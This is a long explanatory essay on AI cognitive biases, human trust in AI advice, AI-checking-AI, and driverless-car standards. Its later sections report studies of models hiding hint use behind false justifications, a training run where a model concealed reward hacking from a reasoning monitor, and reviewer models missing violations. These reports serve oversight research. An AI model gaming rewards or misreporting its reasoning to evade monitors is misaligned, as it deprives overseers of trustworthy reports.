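Jhang's experiments include the most recent general-purpose models in this group of studies, though not GPT-6.2 Astra, and show that some classic errors have diminished. All six set-ups, including Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without reasoning, came close to the correct answers on newly written base-rate problems that presented the figures clearly. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-reasoning Gemini correctly rated a conjunction (two claims both being true) as less likely than the less likely claim alone. Jhang also cites a study in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5% of people's.

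The results were different for hindsight bias, people's tendency to exaggerate how predictable something was once they know how it turned out. Jhang told the models an outcome, asked them to set it aside, and had them estimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at both levels gave lower probabilities on average than they had given without knowing the outcome. The shifts were small, but they were in the opposite direction from people's, as were most of Kraishan's.

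### Where the biases come from

Researchers usually attribute AI's human-like errors to human text, human feedback or the size of the model. Comparing an old model with a new one can't show which one is responsible, because all three tend to change together.

The simplest explanation for errors that lean the same way as people's, such as anchoring, is that models learn them from text written by people. That doesn't explain why models would overcorrect for framing or hindsight, so later training presumably matters too. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a 2024 study by Itay Itzhak and colleagues, who compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They found that tuning could add biases the original model lacked, so the text it first learned from can't be the whole explanation. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues had found the opposite change,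 with intuitive errors that were common in earlier GPT models largely gone in ChatGPT.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback made the advanced models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs. Their comparison of large and small models only weakly supports the second idea, because although Llama 3's two sizes had similar designs and training data, the small model in other families was often a compressed copy of the large one. Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained models to sound rational until they overshot. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model on different kinds of feedback and then give them the same new questions.

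Limited time to think may explain anchoring in people, but it is unlikely to be the cause in AI models. If it were, anchoring should shrink when a model thinks longer before it answers, and in Kraishan's experiment it didn't.

A model can therefore have a human-like bias even if its developer didn't deliberately copy anyone's decisions, and the developer can't assume that a model without the human bias is unbiased. Suppose an insurer uses a model to judge whether a customer should have foreseen an accident. A human claims handler who knows the accident happened will tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, and will blame careful customers. A model that overcorrects for this will excuse negligent customers, and an audit that checks only for the human error won't detect the problem.

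## Whether people trust machines that err as they do

Today's models share some human errors and reverse others, which could affect how readily people rely on them. Kahneman thought that the kind of error mattered. In *A Conversation on Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), an interview at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he described a possible modern Turing test. AIhub's *#NeurIPS2021 invited talks round-up* (2022) reports his suggestion that a machine might pass if it made the kinds of mistakes that people make but avoided those that people find funny or absurd. He wondered whether there was a finite list of absurd mistakes that engineers could work through. Earlier in 2021, he told the *Observer* that when AI makes a mistake, it "looks completely foolish to humans or almost evil" (Adams, *Daniel Kahneman*, 2021).

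His test depends on the type of mistakes a machine makes, not on how many it makes. A program that made one ridiculous error a year would fail, while one that was wrong as often as a tired clerk might pass. Passing could therefore make people trust a machine, meaning that they are willing to rely on it, without giving them a good reason to. Trust is warranted when it depends on the machine's accuracy, so that people accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

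### Advisers with human-like and opposite errors

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested Kahneman's idea on 901 people. The three tasks were judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicting whether a defendant would commit a new crime within two years, and predicting whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again.

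First, 305 people answered 50 questions on one of the tasks without help, which showed the researchers where people tend to go wrong. They then made artificial advisers by changing some of the correct answers. Human-like advisers were wrong on the questions most people got wrong, opposite advisers were wrong on those most people got right, and a third kind was wrong at random. Within each task, the researchers compared advisers with the same accuracy, either 84% or the accuracy of a majority vote of people (60% to 76%).

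One of the defendants was a 27-year-old man charged with domestic violence, who had three prior crimes. Another was a 34-year-old woman charged with possessing cocaine, who had twelve. About nine in ten people predicted that each would reoffend, but only the woman did. The human-like adviser predicted that both would reoffend, making the same mistake about the man as most people. The opposite adviser predicted that neither would, and was wrong about the woman.

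The other 596 people answered each question, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. They had 25 practice questions, with feedback on their own answers and the adviser's, and then 25 more on which they won or lost 10 cents each time. The last two rows of this table are estimates from the researchers' statistical model:

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
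| Adviser disagreed with the person's first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Person took the opposing advice | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Took it when it was right | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Took it when it was wrong | 34% | 21% | 12% |

People were much more willing to change their minds for a human-like adviser. They also rated it as more useful, predictable and accurate than its opposite, though the two were equally accurate. Yet people's final answers improved slightly more with the opposite adviser, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

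Both results can hold because the opposite adviser disagreed with people on 57 of every 100 questions, compared with 26 for the human-like adviser. People switched to the opposite adviser's answer in 26% of those disagreements, or about 15 times per 100 questions. They switched to the human-like adviser's answer in 43% of disagreements, or about 11 times per 100 questions.

The opposite adviser could also have improved people's answers more. Suppose there are 70 easy questions, which 80% of people get right, and 30 hard ones, which 30% get right. On average, a person working alone gets 65 right. An adviser that is wrong only on the hard questions will disagree with this person 23 times and be right in 14 of those cases. The opposite adviser, which is wrong on 30 of the easy questions instead, will disagree 53 times and be right in 29. Someone who always knew which advice to take could get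 79 right with the first adviser and 94 with the second. The people in the experiment did worse than was possible with either adviser, and the gap was larger with the opposite one.

Some of their reluctance was sensible. The opposite adviser's wrong advice came on questions that most people found easy, and they rejected nearly all of it. They also rejected more of its good advice, but often on questions where most people were wrong and may have felt sure of their answers. So the 17-point gap partly reflects people's confidence on particular questions, not just distrust of the adviser. The ratings are better evidence of unwarranted trust, because people had seen each adviser's record and still thought the human-like one was more accurate.

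A designer who wants people to accept a few important warnings might prefer human-like errors, and one who wants the most accurate decisions might prefer the opposite kind. Real advisers would probably differ less than the study's artificial ones. The participants were online volunteers, and judges might respond differently.

### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

People may distrust a machine for its mistakes even when those mistakes aren't absurd. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's predictions and a person's, usually their own. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using eight facts about each student. Some first saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they had done, some did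 both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students.

The model's predictions were better than people's, with a correlation with the results of 0.53 compared with 0.16. But people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen only the model's predictions rated their confidence in it at 2.49 and in themselves at 2.60.

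Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but this group was among the least likely to choose it. In two of the studies, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's errors reduced confidence in that person in only one. This is a problem for the idea behind Kahneman's test, because the model's errors were ordinary misses like people's own, only smaller.

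*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, reports the reverse. People estimated a quantity from an image, or predicted how popular songs would be or who would be attracted to whom. They followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made them less accurate.

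The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Even in the aversion studies, people who had not yet seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in themselves. People seem to expect a lot from algorithms and to lose confidence sharply after seeing them fail. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's judgment rather than their own, though they caution that this compares separate studies.

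In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Other studies have found that reliance also depends on whether a task seems objective or a matter of taste, and on whether the researchers call the algorithm a novice or an expert. *In Praise of Computation* found that people split about evenly when given a simple choice between a human decision-maker and an algorithm in a variety of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

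### Predicting where a model will fail

People can rely on a machine for the right tasks only if they can tell which tasks it will get wrong. They can often guess this about another person, because someone who solves a hard algebra problem can almost certainly add two fractions. Language models have been less predictable, sometimes failing at tasks that people find easy while succeeding at much harder ones.

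In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people how a model or a person had answered one question, and asked whether the same model or person would get another one right. They collected about 19,000 judgments across 79 tasks. People were worse at predicting models than at predicting other people, and they changed their minds more after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

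The researchers then worked out which questions people would choose to give each model, based on what those people had seen it do. When mistakes had serious consequences, GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than less capable models did, because its successes led people to trust it with questions that it then got wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may fail at fewer easy tasks. But a model can still become more accurate overall without its remaining errors becoming easier to predict.

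If absurd errors put people off, a tool that fails at easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. Earlier studies found that people judge a model less accurate after it fails at an easy task. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also use such a model less. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, from three boxes in a row to more complex ones with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

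People bid less after seeing more failures, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. They also bid slightly less after seeing the tool fail on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) than on hard ones (25 cents), but that difference could be chance. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more, so odd errors may affect those expectations more than they affect bids.

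Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind a machine that is unlike them if they can learn its pattern. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. In this experiment the pattern was easy to spot because the diagrams appeared in rough order of difficulty. It would be harder to learn in ordinary use.

The bids also show roughly how well trust tracked accuracy. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. Its value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. This suggests that people responded in the right direction but perhaps too weakly. The small drop isn't clearly a mistake, though, because people had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability.

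### Moral advice

Moral questions usually have no agreed answer to check an adviser against, so people have to judge the adviser by its reasoning. Simon Myers and Jim Everett studied this in four experiments with 2,604 people, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025). A utilitarian adviser recommends whatever produces the most good overall, counting everyone's interests equally. It might advise killing one person to save five, whereas another adviser would say that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the result.

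People trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they trusted utilitarian advisers, whether human or AI, less than those who followed moral rules. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human who gave the same advice.

In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found that people prefer partners who refuse to sacrifice a stranger for the greater good, and trust them with more money. One possible reason is that someone who would sacrifice a stranger might also sacrifice a friend. That concern is reasonable when choosing a friend but matters less when choosing an adviser, who only makes recommendations.

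These results bear only partly on the choice between human-like and ideal reasoning. The experiments show that people distrust utilitarian values, especially in a machine, but not that they distrust consistent reasoning as such. An expected-utility maximiser need not be utilitarian, since it could give its owner's interests more weight than anyone else's or treat some acts as forbidden.

### Relying on AI too much

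Newer experiments with chatbots have found people trusting AI when they shouldn't. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation each time.

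In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the questions, and when they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone.

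Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of their own judgment. The 80% figure overstates how often that happened, because more than half of people's unaided answers were wrong too. Some people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, and others may have thought about its explanation and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the wrong advice did harm.

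These were the sort of mistakes that Kahneman's test allows, and most people who saw them accepted them. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that made absurd mistakes, so it can't show that people accepted these because they were human-like. But it does show that a machine can avoid absurd mistakes and still mislead people.

Access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so if they kept using it in the same way, they would gain on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But they were poor at telling its good answers from its bad ones. People did better in a later experiment that paid them for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% among people who had neither payment nor feedback.

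Sometimes it is best to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose an AI model that nearly always answered wrongly. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined only 3%.

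People had no reason to withhold the AI's guess in that experiment, because declining to answer earned nothing, but they also came to believe the guesses. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Across the experiments without payment, 28% of answers were correct without AI and 9% with it, so some people who used AI got answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

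Money helped a little in another experiment, where people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely right than wrong. Those without AI declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and lost about half a cent per question on average. Those with AI declined 8%, got 16% right and lost about 6 cents per question. Showing the advice automatically, as search engines now do, had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

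Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so that following it could not be a sensible way to save effort. This makes the harm clear, but participants had no obvious way to know the AI was so unreliable on this subject. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. With such an AI, answering more often would be an improvement.

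Over-reliance and algorithm aversion may both depend on whether people can see the machine's errors. The business-school predictions were shown with the true results, so the model's errors were obvious. In most of the chatbot experiments, people saw a fluent answer and never learned whether it was correct, which is also how they usually get AI advice outside a laboratory.

### Whether a human manner adds to unearned trust

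A chatbot can sound like a person even if its errors are nothing like a person's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people may mistake fluent, confident and personal language for accuracy or expertise. This is plausible because people who explain a subject fluently often know it, while a language model can write fluently about almost anything.

The experiments give this worry some support. In 2024, Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 people use a simulated chatbot. When it spoke its answers aloud as well as displaying them, people saw it as more human and rated its information as more accurate. Accuracy ratings also rose when it called itself "I" instead of "the system", but only for one topic. In 2016, Ewart de Visser and colleagues found that people's trust held up better after errors when an adviser seemed more human. This would help people keep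 trusting a good adviser after an occasional mistake, but it would also make them slower to stop trusting a bad one.

However, some human ways of speaking reduce unearned trust. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When it began an uncertain answer with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. This works in practice only if a model expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

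## Which errors human overseers can catch

People who don't know enough about a task often hesitate or say so, which helps whoever checks their work decide where to look. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that institutions have long relied on such clues and that language models don't provide them.

They write that human mistakes tend to cluster and to come at the edge of what a person knows. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong and answer "I don't know" to some. Tiredness predictably makes mistakes more common, so casinos rotate their dealers. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments to make sure none is left inside the patient.

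By their account, a language model may be as likely to output that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, and it words both errors with equal confidence. A company that has seen a model explain what makes a product profitable still can't be sure that the model won't make a basic error about what money is.

Schneier and Sanders allow for some exceptions. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, just as they alter people's answers to opinion polls. Some models retrieve information better from the beginning and end of a long document than from the middle, perhaps as people do.

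### Human-like errors or new checks

One proposed remedy is to train models to make more human-like mistakes. Developers already reward models for answers that people rate highly, and they could penalise a mistake more heavily the harder it is for people to understand. Every existing safeguard, from copy-editing to appeals, would then work on machines too. But such a penalty might only teach a model to replace odd mistakes with plausible ones, without making it more accurate.

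The other remedy is to build new checks for the mistakes machines make. This doesn't require changing how the model errs, and it can use methods that people would never put up with, such as asking the same question repeatedly in slightly different words. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 30% of the time, at random, an overseer who asks five times and takes the majority answer cuts the chance of error to about 16%.

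Repeating a question doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, as Jev did on some of the problems like Linda's, but varying the question can. An overseer who had tried the options in both orders would have seen Jev's answers contradict each other on two of those problems, even without knowing the right answer. Schneier and Sanders also suggest making models double-check their work, but they warn that a model may produce a plausible explanation for a ridiculous answer.

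### When the reviewer would have made the same mistake

The case for human-like errors depends on people being good at spotting them. Almost half of the doctors and students given the Harvard disease problem gave the wrong answer of 95%. They would have seen nothing wrong if a machine had given the same answer, though everyone in the group would have noticed an impossible answer like 150%.

The share of cases in which an error gets past a reviewer is:

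errors let through = system's error rate × share of its errors that the reviewer misses

Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases. A reviewer who misses 20% of those errors leaves errors in 2% of all cases. A reviewer who shares the system's blind spots and misses 80% of them leaves errors in 8%. The system would have to err in only 2.5% of cases for the second reviewer to leave as few errors as the first. These figures are invented, but in the adviser experiment people did accept wrong advice more often when its errors were human-like.

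A familiar error is therefore easier to anticipate but may be harder to see. Whether familiarity helps depends on the kind of check. When a nurse counts the instruments after surgery, the count reveals a missing one even if neither the nurse nor the surgeon remembers where it went. A form with a field for how common the disease is would help a doctor who tends to forget base rates. If a procedure already exists to catch a known error, there is an advantage in having machines make that error rather than a stranger one. But human-like errors are more dangerous when the only safeguard is a person judging whether the answer looks right.

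### When AI checks AI

People can't read everything that language models write, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. The reviewer may then share the system's blind spots even if no person does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so the measure removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

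similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90 out of 100 questions right, and each question has four options. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 81 questions and both to be wrong on one, where they would have a one-in-three chance of choosing the same wrong option. Chance agreement is therefore about 81.3%. Now suppose that both are in fact wrong on seven questions and choose the same wrong option on six of them. Both are then right on 87, so they agree on 93, and their similarity is about 0.63. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

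Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is expected, because an accurate judge will resemble other accurate models. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice questions with known answers, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

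In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) explain how a model that grades other models' answers can misjudge them without any favouritism. If the judge would give a wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer correct when another model gives it, and mark down a better model for giving the right one. In their tests, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

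Both teams also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues looked at 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models made similar errors even across companies, and nobody has shown why. These tests used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so it is unclear how far the pattern holds for long pieces of work.

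A more recent test suggests that models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen independent models, each right 70% of the time, would reach about 95% by majority vote. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

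These findings complicate Schneier and Sanders's account, because an AI error can look random to a person and still be the error most other models would make. A second model is then a poor check on the first, even if someone asks it many times.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a similar problem in a security simulation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning, it missed 51%. The institute warns that models from the same family may miss similar problems. This may explain the result, but OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the reviewer got worse or include how many records it read.

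The obvious response is to choose a reviewer that makes different mistakes, even if it is less capable. Goel and colleagues found some indirect evidence that such differences help. When they trained larger models on smaller models' answers, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes.

### Reading the reasoning

An overseer who sees only an answer has to redo the work to check it. With a reasoning model, the overseer can also read the written steps, known as the chain of thought, and object to a wrong one. Nobody can do this with a person's silent deliberation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describe monitoring these steps as "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety".

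*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier research finding that models can't solve sufficiently hard problems without written steps, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. On such problems the steps are part of the calculation, which gives overseers a good reason to check them for errors. The steps still have to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow them, and they have to cover everything a reader would need to reach the same answer.

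Coverage is the doubtful part, because a model's stated reasons could be as poor a guide to how it reached its answer as Kahneman thought people's often were. Researchers test this by planting an influence and seeing whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did so with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
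3. If the model switches to the hinted option, a second model reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The models switched 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The best model did so 89.9% of the time and the worst 39.7%. Neither larger models nor those that wrote more were consistently more open. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

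| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. Many overseers would benefit more from the reverse, because a customer's or manager's opinion is a much more common influence than a stolen answer key.

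The percentages depend on the method. When Young used a keyword search backed by a panel of three models to decide what counted as an acknowledgment, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were blunter. A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance when there are only four options. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to give more faithful reasoning, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

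Overseers also need access to the reasoning, because the final answer shown to users leaves out much more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for mentions of the hint. Among cases where a hint had changed the answer, the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% and only in the final answer in 0.5%. A model can mention a hint and claim to ignore it, so a mention is weaker evidence than an acknowledgment, but a reader would still know what to look into.

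### What an omission means

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since a model can leave out a hint without giving false reasons. Any short account in words has to leave out most of what happens inside a large network. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful by other measures. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps even when those steps don't mention it, and that models mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length.

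Suppose a model is told that a professor favours option B, and then writes an argument for B that never mentions the professor. The argument may have led the model to B, and it is useful because an overseer can check whether it is sound. But the overseer won't learn that the model would have argued for C if the professor had preferred C, and so won't know to look for the case for C.

Exame describes another Anthropic experiment, in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of disclosing that they had used the hints. Young reports that they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

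In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sensibly propose to keep using written reasoning to communicate and to monitor models, but not to accept it as an explanation until somebody has verified that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Reading this reasoning does catch some problems. Exame mentions tests in which monitors found problems in the reasoning that they missed when they saw only the model's actions. Google also counts such monitoring among its most effective techniques, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the company's safety report.

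### Google's training run

Overseers who read that a model is taking a shortcut may be tempted to penalise it for writing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident, because a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means getting a high grade without properly doing the task.

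*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. An overseer who watched only the words would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

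This was one small run, not part of any model Google released, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. But in a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty most likely caused the decline in the first run. Google says it avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, and it urges other companies to keep reasoning transparent too.

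Restraint in training may not be enough to keep models' written reasoning useful for oversight. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported OpenAI's finding that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which was reassuring for anyone who relied on that reasoning to monitor them. By October, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra had much more control and was looking into other ways to monitor models, including examining their internal activity.

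Readable steps help an overseer only as far as they reflect the computation that produced the answer, and reading them more carefully can't show whether they do. The hint experiments avoided this problem by comparing answers. Whatever the model wrote, researchers knew that the professor's opinion had mattered because adding it changed the answer. An overseer can test a loan decision or a diagnosis the same way, by removing a detail that should make no difference and running the case again. This also helps with shared blind spots, because a reviewer who would have accepted either answer can still see that they differ.

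## The standard set for driverless cars

Anyone who checks a machine's decisions also has to decide how good those decisions must be. Governments have had to set that standard for driverless cars. Unlike most fields, driving also has a record of how machines compare with people over hundreds of millions of miles.

### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety standard on human drivers. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without them.

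The government published a draft in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*. According to the paper, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a machine could beat it largely because it doesn't get drunk or tired, and still drive worse than a careful person.

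The Act allows a standard higher than the careful driver's, but the draft uses "equivalent". The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that one might add to international requirements, and that setting one would delay the safety benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought "equivalent" was too low. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, said that driverless cars should "be held to a higher standard".

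The draft lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour that examiners can test, such as obeying traffic law and anticipating hazards. It sets no numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has too few driverless cars to show whether they meet such a target, and collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full regime.

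### The careful driver in numbers

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* turns the careful driver into a formula. (UNECE is the United Nations' economic commission for Europe.) The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a highway, and it requires them to avoid any crash that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. To find out which crashes those are, engineers can simulate a driver. When another car cuts in, the simulation goes like this:

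1. The other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver's car starts to slow down.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

The simulated driver brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car moves into its lane at a steady 30 km/h. The gap shrinks by 8.3 metres every second, losing about 9.6 metres before braking starts and another 7 before the speeds match. The crash counts as preventable if the gap was at least 17 metres when the other car strayed. A machine that started braking half a second sooner would need only about 12 metres. UNECE expects that some systems will avoid crashes that people could not, but the test doesn't require it.

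The regulation also offers an alternative model, in which the driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the risk. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in the United States in which another car cut in and the driver braked in time. The model with fixed delays generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. The anticipating model generally braked much earlier than the real drivers, perhaps because it was too sensitive to sideways movements. The sample includes only drivers who avoided a crash, but this makes human drivers look only slightly better, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes.

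The same phrase can therefore describe quite different drivers. A broader UN regulation on automated driving also uses it, and the British government expected that regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Under draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply the phrase, and no one approach is assumed to be better.

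### A driver who never looks away

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has its own model of a good driver. The model, called NIEON for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", is never drunk, tired or distracted.

NIEON has no fixed reaction time, because people react quickly to some hazards and slowly to others. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the underlying idea, which is that a driver expects something, such as that the car ahead will keep moving, and gives up that belief as surprising evidence accumulates. Waymo's researchers mark when the surprising evidence begins and when the danger has become clear. They call the time between the two the ramp-up time, and estimate:

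response time = a + b × ramp-up time

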